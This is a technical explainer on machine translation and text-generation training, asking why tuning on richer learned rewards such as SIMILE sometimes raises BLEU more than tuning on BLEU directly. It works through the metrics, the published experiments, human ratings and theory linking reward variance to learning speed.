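# When training on a richer reward improves a simpler metric more than training on that metric directly

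## Background: metrics, rewards and why the result is surprising

A text-generating model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and it translates, summarizes or writes code by producing a probable sequence. Engineers usually train such a model first to imitate examples that people wrote, and then tune it to score well on an automatic measure of the finished text. The natural choice for that measure is the target metric, which is the one they will use to compare models in the end, such as word overlap with a human translation or the share of programs that pass every test. Using the target metric as the reward in tuning is called direct optimization.

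Some teams have instead tuned models on a richer reward, a score that draws finer or more meaningful distinctions between outputs and usually comes from a second trained model. In some of these experiments, the model also did better on the target metric, on unseen data, than a model tuned on that metric directly. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) reports this reversal in translation, using a score for similarity of meaning as the reward, and calls the gain "a welcome surprise". Researchers disagree about the cause. The richer reward may be easier to learn from, it may be a better measure of quality, or the result may be fragile and owe little to the reward.

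### From imitation to a score for whole outputs

The imitation stage is maximum likelihood training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, write its objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N^{(s)}}\log P\bigl(y_n^{(s)}\mid x^{(s)},y_{<n}^{(s)};\theta\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x^{(s)}$ for the $s$-th of $S$ inputs, $y_n^{(s)}$ for the $n$-th word of the human-written output that goes with it (the reference), $y_{<n}^{(s)}$ for the words before that one, and $N^{(s)}$ for the length of the reference. Training raises this sum, so the model gets better at guessing the next word of a correct text.

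Ranzato and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of this way of training in 2015. During training the model only continues correct text, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. The loss also measures errors word by word, while users care about the whole sentence.

Minimum risk training addresses both. For an input $x$, the engineers let the model produce a list of candidate outputs $U(x)$, score each candidate $y$ with a reward $R(y)$, and lower the expected cost over the list:

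$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\theta)=\sum_{y\in U(x)}q_\theta(y)\,\bigl(1-R(y)\bigr),\qquad q_\theta(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in U(x)}p_\theta(y'\mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole output $y$, and $q_\theta(y)$ is the same probability rescaled so that the probabilities in the list sum to one. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 (lower is better). A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the expected loss to −0.83.

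The recipes differ in details that matter. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 candidates per sentence and added the human reference to the list. Wieting and colleagues used the eight best candidates from the model's own search, left the reference out, and combined the risk with the likelihood loss from the imitation stage, giving the likelihood loss a weight of 0.2 to 0.4.

A policy gradient method drops the fixed list and maximizes the expected reward over everything the model might say, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)]$. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is

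$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The baseline $b$ is typically the average reward of recent samples. Each update raises the probability of outputs that score above $b$ and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ is therefore zero. A good baseline reduces the variance of gradient estimates made from a few samples.

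The two methods are closer than they look. Differentiating the risk gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}=-\sum_{y\in U(x)}q_\theta(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-\bar R\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with $\bar R$ the weighted average reward of the list, so minimum risk training has a baseline built in. In both formulas only differences in reward move the model: if every candidate gets the same score, the gradient over that list is exactly zero. And neither formula differentiates $R$ itself. The reward enters as a plain number, so an engineer can take out a word-overlap score, put in a neural network, and leave the rest of the training alone. That swap is the experiment on which the whole question rests.

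### The target metrics

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, is the standard overlap score in translation. It rests on n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with each n-gram counting at most as often as it occurs there. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\bigl(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\bigr)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

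where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. The factor in front, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a candidate shorter than the reference.

If the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "police kill the gunman", three of the candidate's four words match, so $p_1=3/4$. Only one of its three word pairs, "the gunman", matches, so $p_2=1/3$. Neither of its three-word sequences matches, nor does its one four-word sequence, so $p_3=p_4=0$ and the product is zero. Zeros like this are common in single sentences, so engineers who use BLEU as a reward smooth it. Wieting and colleagues add one to all the counts except those for single words. That gives $p_2=2/4$, $p_3=1/3$ and $p_4=1/2$. The product is then $1/16$, and its fourth root is 0.5. The lengths are equal, so the penalty is 1 and the smoothed BLEU is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to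 100.

"The gunman kill police" also scores exactly 0.5 by the same arithmetic. "The gunman killed police", a fluent sentence with the facts reversed, gets 0.54, while "police fatally shot the gunman", which is accurate, gets 0.38. BLEU behaves better over a whole test set, because it adds up counts from thousands of sentences before dividing. But a reward has to score one output at a time, so optimizing BLEU directly nearly always means optimizing a smoothed, single-sentence variant of it.

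Popović's chrF (2015) compares runs of characters instead of words. It averages precision $P$ (the share of the candidate's character runs that the reference contains) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's runs that the candidate contains) over lengths of one to six characters. It then combines them as $(1+\beta^2)PR/(\beta^2P+R)$, commonly with $\beta=2$, which weights recall more heavily. A wrong word ending lowers chrF less than it lowers BLEU, because a word like "kill" still shares four letters in a row with "killed".

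Summaries are usually scored with ROUGE, a family of metrics that Lin defined in the 2004 paper *ROUGE*, which is also the source of the police example. ROUGE-N is recall over word n-grams, the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each has one matching word pair, but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

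Code has a target of another sort. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a program as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, and define pass@k as the chance that at least one of $k$ samples does. With $n$ samples per problem, of which $c$ are correct, their estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

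For $k=1$ this reduces to $c/n$, the share of samples that pass, averaged over problems. Many evaluations draw a single deterministic sample per problem, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does, so each problem scores 0 or 1.

A higher BLEU score need not mean more working code. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for correct and incorrect programs from the same model and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. Pass@1 is very close to what programmers want, so it would be more surprising for a richer reward to outperform direct training on pass@1 than on BLEU. But pass@1 is only as good as its tests. The original benchmark has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and a later version adds about 764 per problem to catch wrong programs that the original tests missed.

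### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a model trained to score text, often on human ratings. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) starts from BERT, a general-purpose network for encoding text. BERT first gets further training on pairs made of a Wikipedia sentence and a randomly altered copy. According to the survey *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), it learns to predict BLEU, ROUGE and several other signals for each pair, including whether one sentence follows logically from the other. It is then fine-tuned on human ratings of real outputs.

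So BLEURT has partly learned to predict BLEU, which makes it a little less surprising that training on BLEURT can raise BLEU. But Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, found only a weak correlation between the two scores on the four best candidates for each sentence. These are roughly the candidates the model chooses between during tuning.

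COMET also takes in the source sentence. In the design described in *COMET* (Rei et al., 2020), an encoder trained on many languages turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a small network uses them to predict a quality score. Training minimizes the squared error against human scores. A second version learns to rank better translations above worse ones. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) lists three kinds of human judgment used to train different COMET models: direct ratings of quality, MQM annotations that mark and weight individual errors, and the amount of editing a person needs to do to fix the translation.

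A reference-free metric, such as CometKiwi or xCOMET-QE from the COMET family, scores an output against the source text alone. It therefore works on text that has no human translation, but its scores contain no direct information about the reference wording later used to compute BLEU or chrF.

Learned metrics tend to agree with human ratings better than overlap scores do. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages and found learned metrics and large language models more dependable than overlap scores for judging individual outputs. A richer reward can also be trained without such ratings, as Wieting and colleagues did using pairs of paraphrases.

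### Three claims that look alike

Start from one model, $\theta_0$, that has been through the imitation stage only. Tune one copy on the target metric $M$ to get $\theta_M$, and another on the richer reward to get $\theta_R$, with the same method and data. Write $M(\theta)$ for a model's score on unseen data and $H(\theta)$ for its score with human judges. Three different statements often pass for the same finding:

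- $M(\theta_R)>M(\theta_0)$: the richer reward improves the target metric over the untuned model.
- $M(\theta_R)>M(\theta_M)$: the richer reward beats direct optimization on the target metric. Only this is the reversal.
- $H(\theta_R)>H(\theta_M)$: people prefer the output of the model tuned on the richer reward.

Training on a richer reward can improve a simpler metric without beating direct training on that metric. In translation from Romanian, Shu and colleagues measured a BLEU of 34.11 for the untuned model, 34.17 after tuning on BLEURT, the richer reward, and 34.47 after tuning on smoothed BLEU. Wieting and colleagues found the opposite order for Turkish, where BLEU rose from 14.47 to 15.10 with direct optimization and to 15.47 with the richer reward. Yet human raters gave the richer-reward model, whose translations tended to repeat themselves, 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the BLEU-trained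 model 1.03.

People can also prefer a model whose BLEU has dropped. For Russian, Shu and colleagues found that BLEURT training lowered BLEU from the untuned model's 34.20 to 33.07, while training on BLEU directly raised it to 35.11. Annotators who compared the two tuned models split evenly on accuracy of meaning, but they judged the BLEURT-trained model more complete in 27% of cases and the BLEU-trained model more complete in 15%. These percentages come from at most fifty sentences, so the difference is about six sentences and shows little more than that such a result is possible.

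### Why the reversal should not happen

Suppose training worked perfectly. Let $\theta^*$ be the setting of the parameters, out of all those the network allows, with the highest possible value of the target metric on the test distribution. The model tuned on the richer reward is also one of the settings the network allows. Hence

$$M(\theta_R)\le M(\theta^*)$$

and there is nothing more to prove. The inequality holds however good the richer reward is. It would hold if the reward were a panel of expert translators. At the optimum, a different reward can tie with direct optimization on the target metric and can never win.

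Earlier results mostly fit the expectation that training on a metric is the best way to improve it. Wieting and colleagues recount that in older statistical translation systems, tuning on a metric usually gave the best result on that metric. Direct optimization could also be very effective for neural systems. Shen and colleagues tuned one on BLEU and raised its BLEU score on Chinese-English validation data from 30.48 to 36.71.

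A reversal therefore has to come from somewhere short of the optimum, and an identity shows where. Write $M_{\text{train}}$ for the target metric on the training data and $G(\theta)=M(\theta)-M_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ for the change in it when the model moves to new data. Then

$$M(\theta_R)-M(\theta_M)=\bigl[M_{\text{train}}(\theta_R)-M_{\text{train}}(\theta_M)\bigr]+\bigl[G(\theta_R)-G(\theta_M)\bigr]$$

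If the left side is positive, at least one bracket on the right is.

The first bracket can be positive only if direct optimization missed a better setting on its own training data and training on the richer reward reached it. Such imperfect optimization is easy to find. One reason is that the reward used in training is rarely the target metric. When Shen and colleagues tuned on translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn an output into the reference relative to the reference's length, they got a rate of 53.83 on validation data. Tuning on BLEU gave a lower, and therefore better, rate of 53.48. They suspected that the cause was the mismatch between a loss on single sentences and a metric over the whole collection. BLEU is not obviously richer than edit rate, so this result is related to the reversal more than an instance of it.

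*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) reports a starker case, in which a 13-billion-parameter translation model was tuned on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected using a metric. When that metric was chrF, the model's chrF score on translations into English fell from 58.53 to 45.32. When it was the reference-free xCOMET-QE, the chrF score rose to 59.83. But the candidates included the human reference, which always wins under chrF because it matches itself perfectly, so the model tuned on chrF was learning to favour human references over machine output in every pair. Removing the references from the candidates closed the gap, with tuning on chrF giving a chrF score of 60.63 and tuning on xCOMET-QE giving 60.59.

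The second bracket concerns how training carries over to new data. A model can raise its training BLEU by fitting the exact wording of the training references, but some of that wording reflects arbitrary choices by the translators, and gains from fitting those choices do not carry over to new sentences. A reward that gives similar scores to several good wordings encourages this fitting less. Training on it might therefore produce lower BLEU than training on BLEU directly when measured on the training references, but higher BLEU on the test set.

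The identity holds for true values, but published tables contain estimates, which are noisy. Many of the gaps at issue are a few tenths of a BLEU point; the Turkish reversal is 0.37. Wieting and colleagues tested that reversal by resampling the test sentences many times and found it statistically significant. Resampling accounts for chance variation in the choice of test sentences, but not in the training run, where a different random seed produces a different model. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

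Scoring both tuned models on the training and test data would largely distinguish the first two causes. If the richer-reward model scores higher on the target metric even on the sentences both models trained on, direct optimization failed to maximize the metric on its own training data. If it scores higher only on new sentences, its advantage comes from better generalization.

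## The view that the richer reward is easier to learn from

On this view, training directly on the target metric works less well because the metric gives too little information about which outputs are better. Wieting and colleagues make the fullest case for it, with BLEU as the target. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, so a candidate that comes closer to the meaning of the reference without using its words scores no higher. Training therefore cannot improve a bad translation gradually through partly correct ones. BLEU also sometimes gives several different candidates the same score.

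If that diagnosis is right, training on a reward that gives partial credit should raise a model's BLEU score more than training on BLEU itself. Wieting and colleagues built such a reward, called SIMILE.

### How SIMILE scores a translation

SIMILE compares a candidate translation $h$ with the human reference $r$. A program first cuts both sentences into subword units, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each unit $w$ has an embedding $e_w$, a list of 300 numbers, and the vector for a whole sentence $s$ is the plain average of the embeddings of its units. The similarity score SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors:

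$$g(s)=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w\in s}e_w,\qquad \text{SIM}(r,h)=\frac{g(r)\cdot g(h)}{\lVert g(r)\rVert\,\lVert g(h)\rVert}$$

A SIM of 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

The embeddings come from training on 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *PARANMT-50M*, had produced a pool of more than 50 million such pairs by machine-translating the foreign side of a large bilingual corpus into English, which gives two English versions of each sentence. For SIMILE, Wieting and colleagues kept only pairs that were close in meaning and shared few three-word sequences. For each pair $(s,s')$ they minimized

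$$\ell(s,s')=\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-\cos(g(s),g(s'))+\cos(g(s),g(t))\bigr)$$

where $t$ is the most similar other sentence in a large batch. The loss reaches zero once $s$ is closer to its paraphrase than to $t$ by the margin $\delta$. The encoder thus learns to give high scores to different wordings of one meaning, which is the case BLEU handles worst.

SIM alone made a bad reward. In early trials it did nothing to stop the model from writing long sentences that repeated words. The formula shows why: "police killed the gunman police killed the gunman" has the same average vector as "police killed the gunman", so its SIM with that reference is exactly 1. A penalty on long outputs only, which Wieting and colleagues tried next, favoured short ones. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length:

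$$\text{LP}(r,h)=e^{\,1-\frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}},\qquad \text{SIMILE}(r,h)=\text{LP}(r,h)^{0.25}\cdot\text{SIM}(r,h)$$

The exponent of 0.25 softens the penalty, which worked slightly better in the first experiments. For the doubled sentence, LP is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the exponent raises it to 0.78. An output that is 25% too long loses only 6% of its score.

An average also ignores word order. "The gunman killed police" contains the same words as the reference, so it gets a perfect SIMILE score of 1, while smoothed BLEU gives it 0.54. SIMILE is therefore richer than BLEU on word choice but poorer on word order. Wieting and colleagues knew that SIMILE does not capture fluency, and relied on the likelihood loss they mixed into the tuning to make up for this.

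### The experiment

Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. The training sets were small, with 207,678 to 284,286 sentence pairs each, and each test set had about 3,000 sentences. Every model trained for 200 passes over its data with the likelihood loss, then for ten passes with the mixed tuning, using eight candidates per sentence. In their published code, the BLEU and SIMILE runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same settings apart from the reward.

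The recipe, including leaving the human reference out of the candidate list, comes from Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They found that adding the reference can destabilize training, because the model learns to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead.

A fourth set of models used a reward made of half BLEU and half SIMILE. The BLEU scores on the test sets were:

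| From | Likelihood only | Tuned on BLEU | Tuned on half and half | Tuned on SIMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.25 | 28.56 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.52 | 17.60 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.26 | 18.44 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.40 | 15.47 |

Tuning on BLEU added 0.36 BLEU points on average, while tuning on SIMILE added 0.79. SIMILE's advantage was statistically significant in all four languages. Tuning on an equal mix of the two produced a lower BLEU score than tuning on SIMILE alone every time.

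These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the version Wieting and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, SIMILE's advantage over BLEU was between 0.22 and 0.33 points, and the half-and-half reward did slightly better than SIMILE in Russian and Turkish. SIMILE kept its advantage over BLEU in the new runs, but the German gap grew from 0.33 to 0.64 when the team changed details of the tuning, so the size of the gap depends on choices that have little to do with the reward.

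The team tried several values of the mixing weight and, for each evaluation metric, reported the model with the best validation score on that metric. The SIMILE models in the table are therefore the ones with the highest validation BLEU, although BLEU was not part of their reward. The BLEU-tuned models were selected by the same rule, so it does not obviously favour either reward. In the conference version, however, the team also tuned the exponent of the length penalty, and there were four combinations of settings to choose from for SIMILE but only two for BLEU. The revision fixed the exponent and used three options for each reward, and the gap did not shrink in any language.

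### Evidence that SIMILE makes training easier

Wieting and colleagues looked for the cause mainly in the German data. Their most direct evidence concerns the spread of scores within candidate lists. The gradient of the risk, written out over pairs of candidates, shows why that spread matters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}=-\sum_{i<j}q_i\,q_j\,(R_i-R_j)\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log p_i-\nabla_\theta\log p_j\bigr)$$

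Here $p_i$, $q_i$ and $R_i$ are the probability, rescaled probability and reward of candidate $i$. Each pair of candidates moves probability from the worse one to the better one in proportion to their difference in reward, so a pair with equal rewards has no effect.

In 86,268 pairs of candidates from the untuned German model (28 pairs from each list of eight), the two SIMILE scores differed 99.0% of the time and the two BLEU scores 85.1%. (The paper prints "≥ 0" for these differences, which must mean "> 0".) The average difference was 4.8 points for SIMILE and 4.3 for BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100.

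The second comparison adds little to the first. If the averages include the tied pairs, then the typical difference among untied pairs is about 5.1 points for BLEU and 4.8 for SIMILE, so BLEU separates those candidates at least as widely as SIMILE does. A small difference in overall scale would matter little anyway, because the mixing weight can compensate for it. For example, lowering the weight of the likelihood loss from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the relative weight of the risk from 2.3 to 4. BLEU's remaining disadvantage is that it gives no guidance on about one pair in seven. The next section sets out a theory of reward variance, in which the spread of rewards under the current model is central to the speed of learning.

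Wieting and colleagues also plotted a histogram of the costs of all candidates, which shows BLEU costs bunched at the high end and SIMILE costs more spread out. This is weaker evidence because the histogram pools candidates for different source sentences, while training compares only candidates for the same sentence.

The extra distinctions a richer reward makes must also favour better translations often enough to help. A random reward would break every tie and teach the model nothing, so counting ties can't show whether those distinctions are useful.

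The validation curves are more relevant to this view. During the ten passes of tuning, the team tracked the expected BLEU and SIMILE costs of the candidate lists on validation data. Both costs fell faster with SIMILE as the reward than with BLEU, and the BLEU cost also ended lower. The effect is consistent but small. In the conference version, the whole vertical axis for the BLEU cost runs from 53.1 to 53.5.

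After one pass, the German model tuned on BLEU scored 27.63 BLEU and the one tuned on SIMILE scored 28.10. The similarity scores printed beside these figures match the conference version, where the final BLEU scores on the test set were 27.95 and 28.28. If the early figures are also test scores, the SIMILE model exceeded the BLEU model's final score after one pass, and the gap between the two models then narrowed from 0.47 to 0.33, as one would expect if much of SIMILE's advantage were faster learning.

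These results all come from sentences the models had not trained on. Wieting and colleagues did not report BLEU on the training sentences, so their curves don't show whether the richer reward is easier to optimize or makes the models fit the wording of the references less closely. Gradual overfitting is a less likely explanation for an advantage that appears after one pass, but it is still possible because the models had already seen every training sentence 200 times before tuning began.

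One experiment contradicted the team's prediction. They reasoned that if BLEU's problem is too few distinct scores, longer candidate lists should help BLEU more than they help SIMILE, because longer lists contain more variety. But when they tuned German models with lists of up to 16 candidates, the models tuned on SIMILE gained more from longer lists, in both BLEU and SIM. They suggest that short lists limit any reward, and that SIMILE is "a better measure overall" once the list is long enough. This may be right, but it concerns how well the reward measures quality rather than how easy it is to learn from.

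Other figures in the paper make the quality explanation look weaker. On two collections of human judgments of translations, SIM had rank correlations with the judges of 0.582 and 0.531, compared with 0.536 and 0.500 for BLEU and 0.589 and 0.572 for METEOR, an older matching metric. The conference version had given BLEU correlations of only 0.130 and 0.097, which would have made SIMILE's superiority as a judge look like the obvious explanation. In the revised figures, SIM agrees with people only modestly more than BLEU does, yet training on SIMILE raised BLEU by more than twice as much on average as training on BLEU did.

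### Which words improve, and the Röszke sentence

The gains from SIMILE are concentrated in particular kinds of words. Wieting and colleagues computed an F1 score for each kind, which combines the share of the model's words that were right with the share of the reference's words that the model produced. For words occurring six to ten times in the test set, tuning on SIMILE gave an F1 score 0.55 points higher than tuning on BLEU, averaged over the four languages. For words occurring more than a thousand times, the difference was 0.08. Numbers gained 1.48 points and nouns 0.63, while determiners such as "the" gained 0.03.

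The averaged embeddings may explain why SIMILE is easier to learn from than BLEU. Earlier work on such encoders found that words carrying much of a sentence's meaning get longer vectors, so they dominate the average. Leaving out a place name therefore changes the direction of the sentence vector much more than leaving out "the", while BLEU counts each as one missing word. As a result, SIMILE gives more weight to the words that a model trained on little data is likely to get wrong.

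A sentence from the German validation data shows the difference. The reference translation is "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke." The model tuned on BLEU produced "Workers are beginning to clean up workers", and the one tuned on SIMILE produced "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up." The first translation omits the town and ends in nonsense, yet it has the higher sentence-level BLEU, 29.15 against 25.97. The longest word sequence that either output shares with the reference is "to clean up", but the accurate translation has more words, so that sequence makes up a smaller share of its n-grams. SIM scores the accurate translation 95.39 and the other 69.12.

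In a second example, the reference is "All that stuff sure does take a toll." BLEU gives a higher score to "None of this takes a toll" (25.98), which contradicts the reference, than to the paraphrase "All of this is certain to take its toll" (18.85).

Wieting and colleagues found these cases by sorting sentences by how strongly the two metrics disagreed, so they are extremes and don't show how often BLEU goes wrong. They do show that BLEU can steer the model in the wrong direction, which is a different problem from missing partial credit. If the two Röszke translations appeared in one candidate list, training on BLEU would shift probability towards the worse one.

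### Human ratings

Translators rated the outputs for 200 test sentences per language on a scale of 0 to 5, according to how well each conveyed the information in the reference:

| From | Likelihood only | Tuned on BLEU | Tuned on SIMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

A rating of 1 means that the topic is right but the meaning is different, so all of these systems were poor. SIMILE came first in three languages. Its lead over BLEU was significant in German and Russian and just short of significance in Czech ($p=0.06$), but it was significantly better than the untuned model only in Russian. Tuning on BLEU raised BLEU in every language but slightly lowered the average rating in three. The ratings are the same in both versions of the paper while the BLEU scores differ, so the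 translators probably rated output from the earlier models.

In Turkish, SIMILE produced the highest BLEU of the three but the worst rating. Its output tended to repeat itself, which was not a significant problem in the other languages. One example of failure, whose source language is not given, has the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants." The untuned model wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants." Tuning on BLEU fixed this completely, while tuning on SIMILE left it unchanged. This is a plausible weakness for a reward built on an average, because repeating an important phrase lowers the reward only a little as long as the sentence stays near the right length.

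Wieting and colleagues suggest that SIMILE needs a model that already translates reasonably well. They note that Turkish had the lowest BLEU before tuning, and that SIMILE's improvement over training on BLEU was largest in German and Russian, where the untuned scores were highest. The human ratings fit this explanation less well than the BLEU scores do, since SIMILE's lead in the ratings was 0.12 in Czech and 0.10 in Russian. The explanation remains a guess because only four languages were tested.

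### Similar rewards in other tasks

If ease of learning fully explained the reversal, other continuous measures of meaning should produce it too. Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) raised a translation model's BLEU score by training it on a similarity score from BERT, as reported in *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*. However, their main comparison is with the baseline model, not with a model trained directly on BLEU.

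Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, saw a flatness similar to the one Wieting and colleagues describe. They trained a model to write sentences with no source text and scored its output against a whole corpus of novels. The n-gram part of the reward stopped rising early in training, while a part based on BERT embeddings kept rising. Adding the embedding part improved the samples, lowering their perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model, from 224 to 118 (lower means less surprising). Real sentences scored 111. But the embedding reward on its own led the model to repeat punctuation and common function words, so Schmidt and Hofmann gave it a weight of a quarter. Even then, 95% of the output was direct speech, compared with 40% of the training data.

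The reversal does not appear in some comparisons where the reward is just as continuous. Tuning on BLEURT, for instance, lowered BLEU in three of the four language pairs that Shu and colleagues tested. O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, trained image-captioning models with either BLEU or a learned sentence-similarity score as the reward. On the MSCOCO test images, the model trained on the learned reward scored higher on BLEU-1, which counts only single words (75.02 versus 74.17), but lower on BLEU-4, the standard version (31.24 versus 34.57). Both models scored far higher than the one trained on likelihood alone, which scored 23.67 on BLEU-4.

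O'Neill and Bollegala had expected to lose some word overlap, since their reward does not require the exact words of the reference. The data may also have helped BLEU as a reward, because each MSCOCO image has five human captions. If the reward counted matches with any of them, BLEU could credit several wordings of the same content. The translation models in the SIMILE experiment had one reference per sentence, and BLEU's lack of partial credit hurts most in that setting.

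## Why a proxy can raise the true reward faster than the true reward itself

Wieting and colleagues attributed SIMILE's advantage partly to the fact that BLEU gives candidates tied scores more often. Later theory makes this argument precise and also shows how partial credit can backfire. Theorists distinguish the true reward, which engineers want to raise, from a proxy, which is the score they train on instead. Here the target metric serves as the true reward, and a richer reward is one kind of proxy.

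### Why likely outputs must differ in score

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible outputs, and give each output $i$ its own adjustable number $\theta_i$, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$, and $J$ is the expected reward:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},\qquad J=\sum_j p_j r_j$$

Theorists call this a tabular policy, because the model is just a table with one entry per output. Raising $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

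$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

So an output needs two things to move its own logit: a reasonable probability, and a reward that differs from the average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an output with a probability of one in a million contributes at most two millionths here, however good it is. For the gradient as a whole,

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2=\sum_i p_i^2(r_i-J)^2\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(r_i-J)^2=\text{Var}(r)$$

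because no probability exceeds one. The right-hand side is the reward variance. When the likely outputs all score alike it is close to zero, and so is the gradient, even if a far better output exists somewhere in the list.

A neural network shares its parameters among outputs, but the same conclusion follows from the policy gradient formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}$$

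The second factor depends on the model and not on the reward. The bound applies to the exact gradient, so drawing more samples does not remove it.

### Accuracy and variance

A small first step does not by itself prove that training is slow, since the gradient might grow quickly afterwards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how long training takes. They compare rewards on two properties. The first is ranking accuracy, which is how often the training reward $r$ orders a pair of outputs as the true reward $r^*$ does:

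$$\text{acc}(r)=\Pr_{y,y'}\bigl[\text{sign}(r(y)-r(y'))=\text{sign}(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\bigr]$$

The other is the variance of the reward over the current model's outputs. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independent outputs. Accuracy depends only on the direction of these differences and variance only on their size, so a reward can have high accuracy and low variance, or the reverse.

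Let $t_\gamma$ be the time it takes for the expected true reward to rise by $\gamma$. For any network that writes text piece by piece through a softmax, and in the limit of very small training steps, Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\text{Var}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}(r)\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1/3}$$

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is computed under the untuned model $\theta_0$. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the model cannot leave the flat region quickly. For tabular policies, the proof gives the stronger exponent of −1/2.

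Because the power is only −1/3, the variance has to fall to an eighth of its value before the minimum time doubles. The factor $C$ is also tiny, and it shrinks with the square of the maximum output length. For a gain of 0.1 and outputs of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), it is about $5\times10^{-9}$ divided by the square of a measure of how strongly the logits respond to changes in the parameters. The theorem therefore describes how the minimum time grows as a reward gets flatter, but it can't be used to predict the length of a real training run.

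It is also one-sided, since high variance does not guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for the simplest policy gradient method: the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance. But that improvement is in the training reward, which may not be the true reward, and the constant of proportionality depends on the model. In the tabular case above, the constant in one such bound is the smallest probability of any output, which is practically zero for text.

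Variance probably accounts for little of SIMILE's advantage. If the standard deviations of SIMILE and BLEU have the same ratio as their average gaps between candidates (4.8 to 4.3), SIMILE's variance is about 25% higher, which lowers the minimum time by only 7%. Yet training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than twice as much as training on BLEU did.

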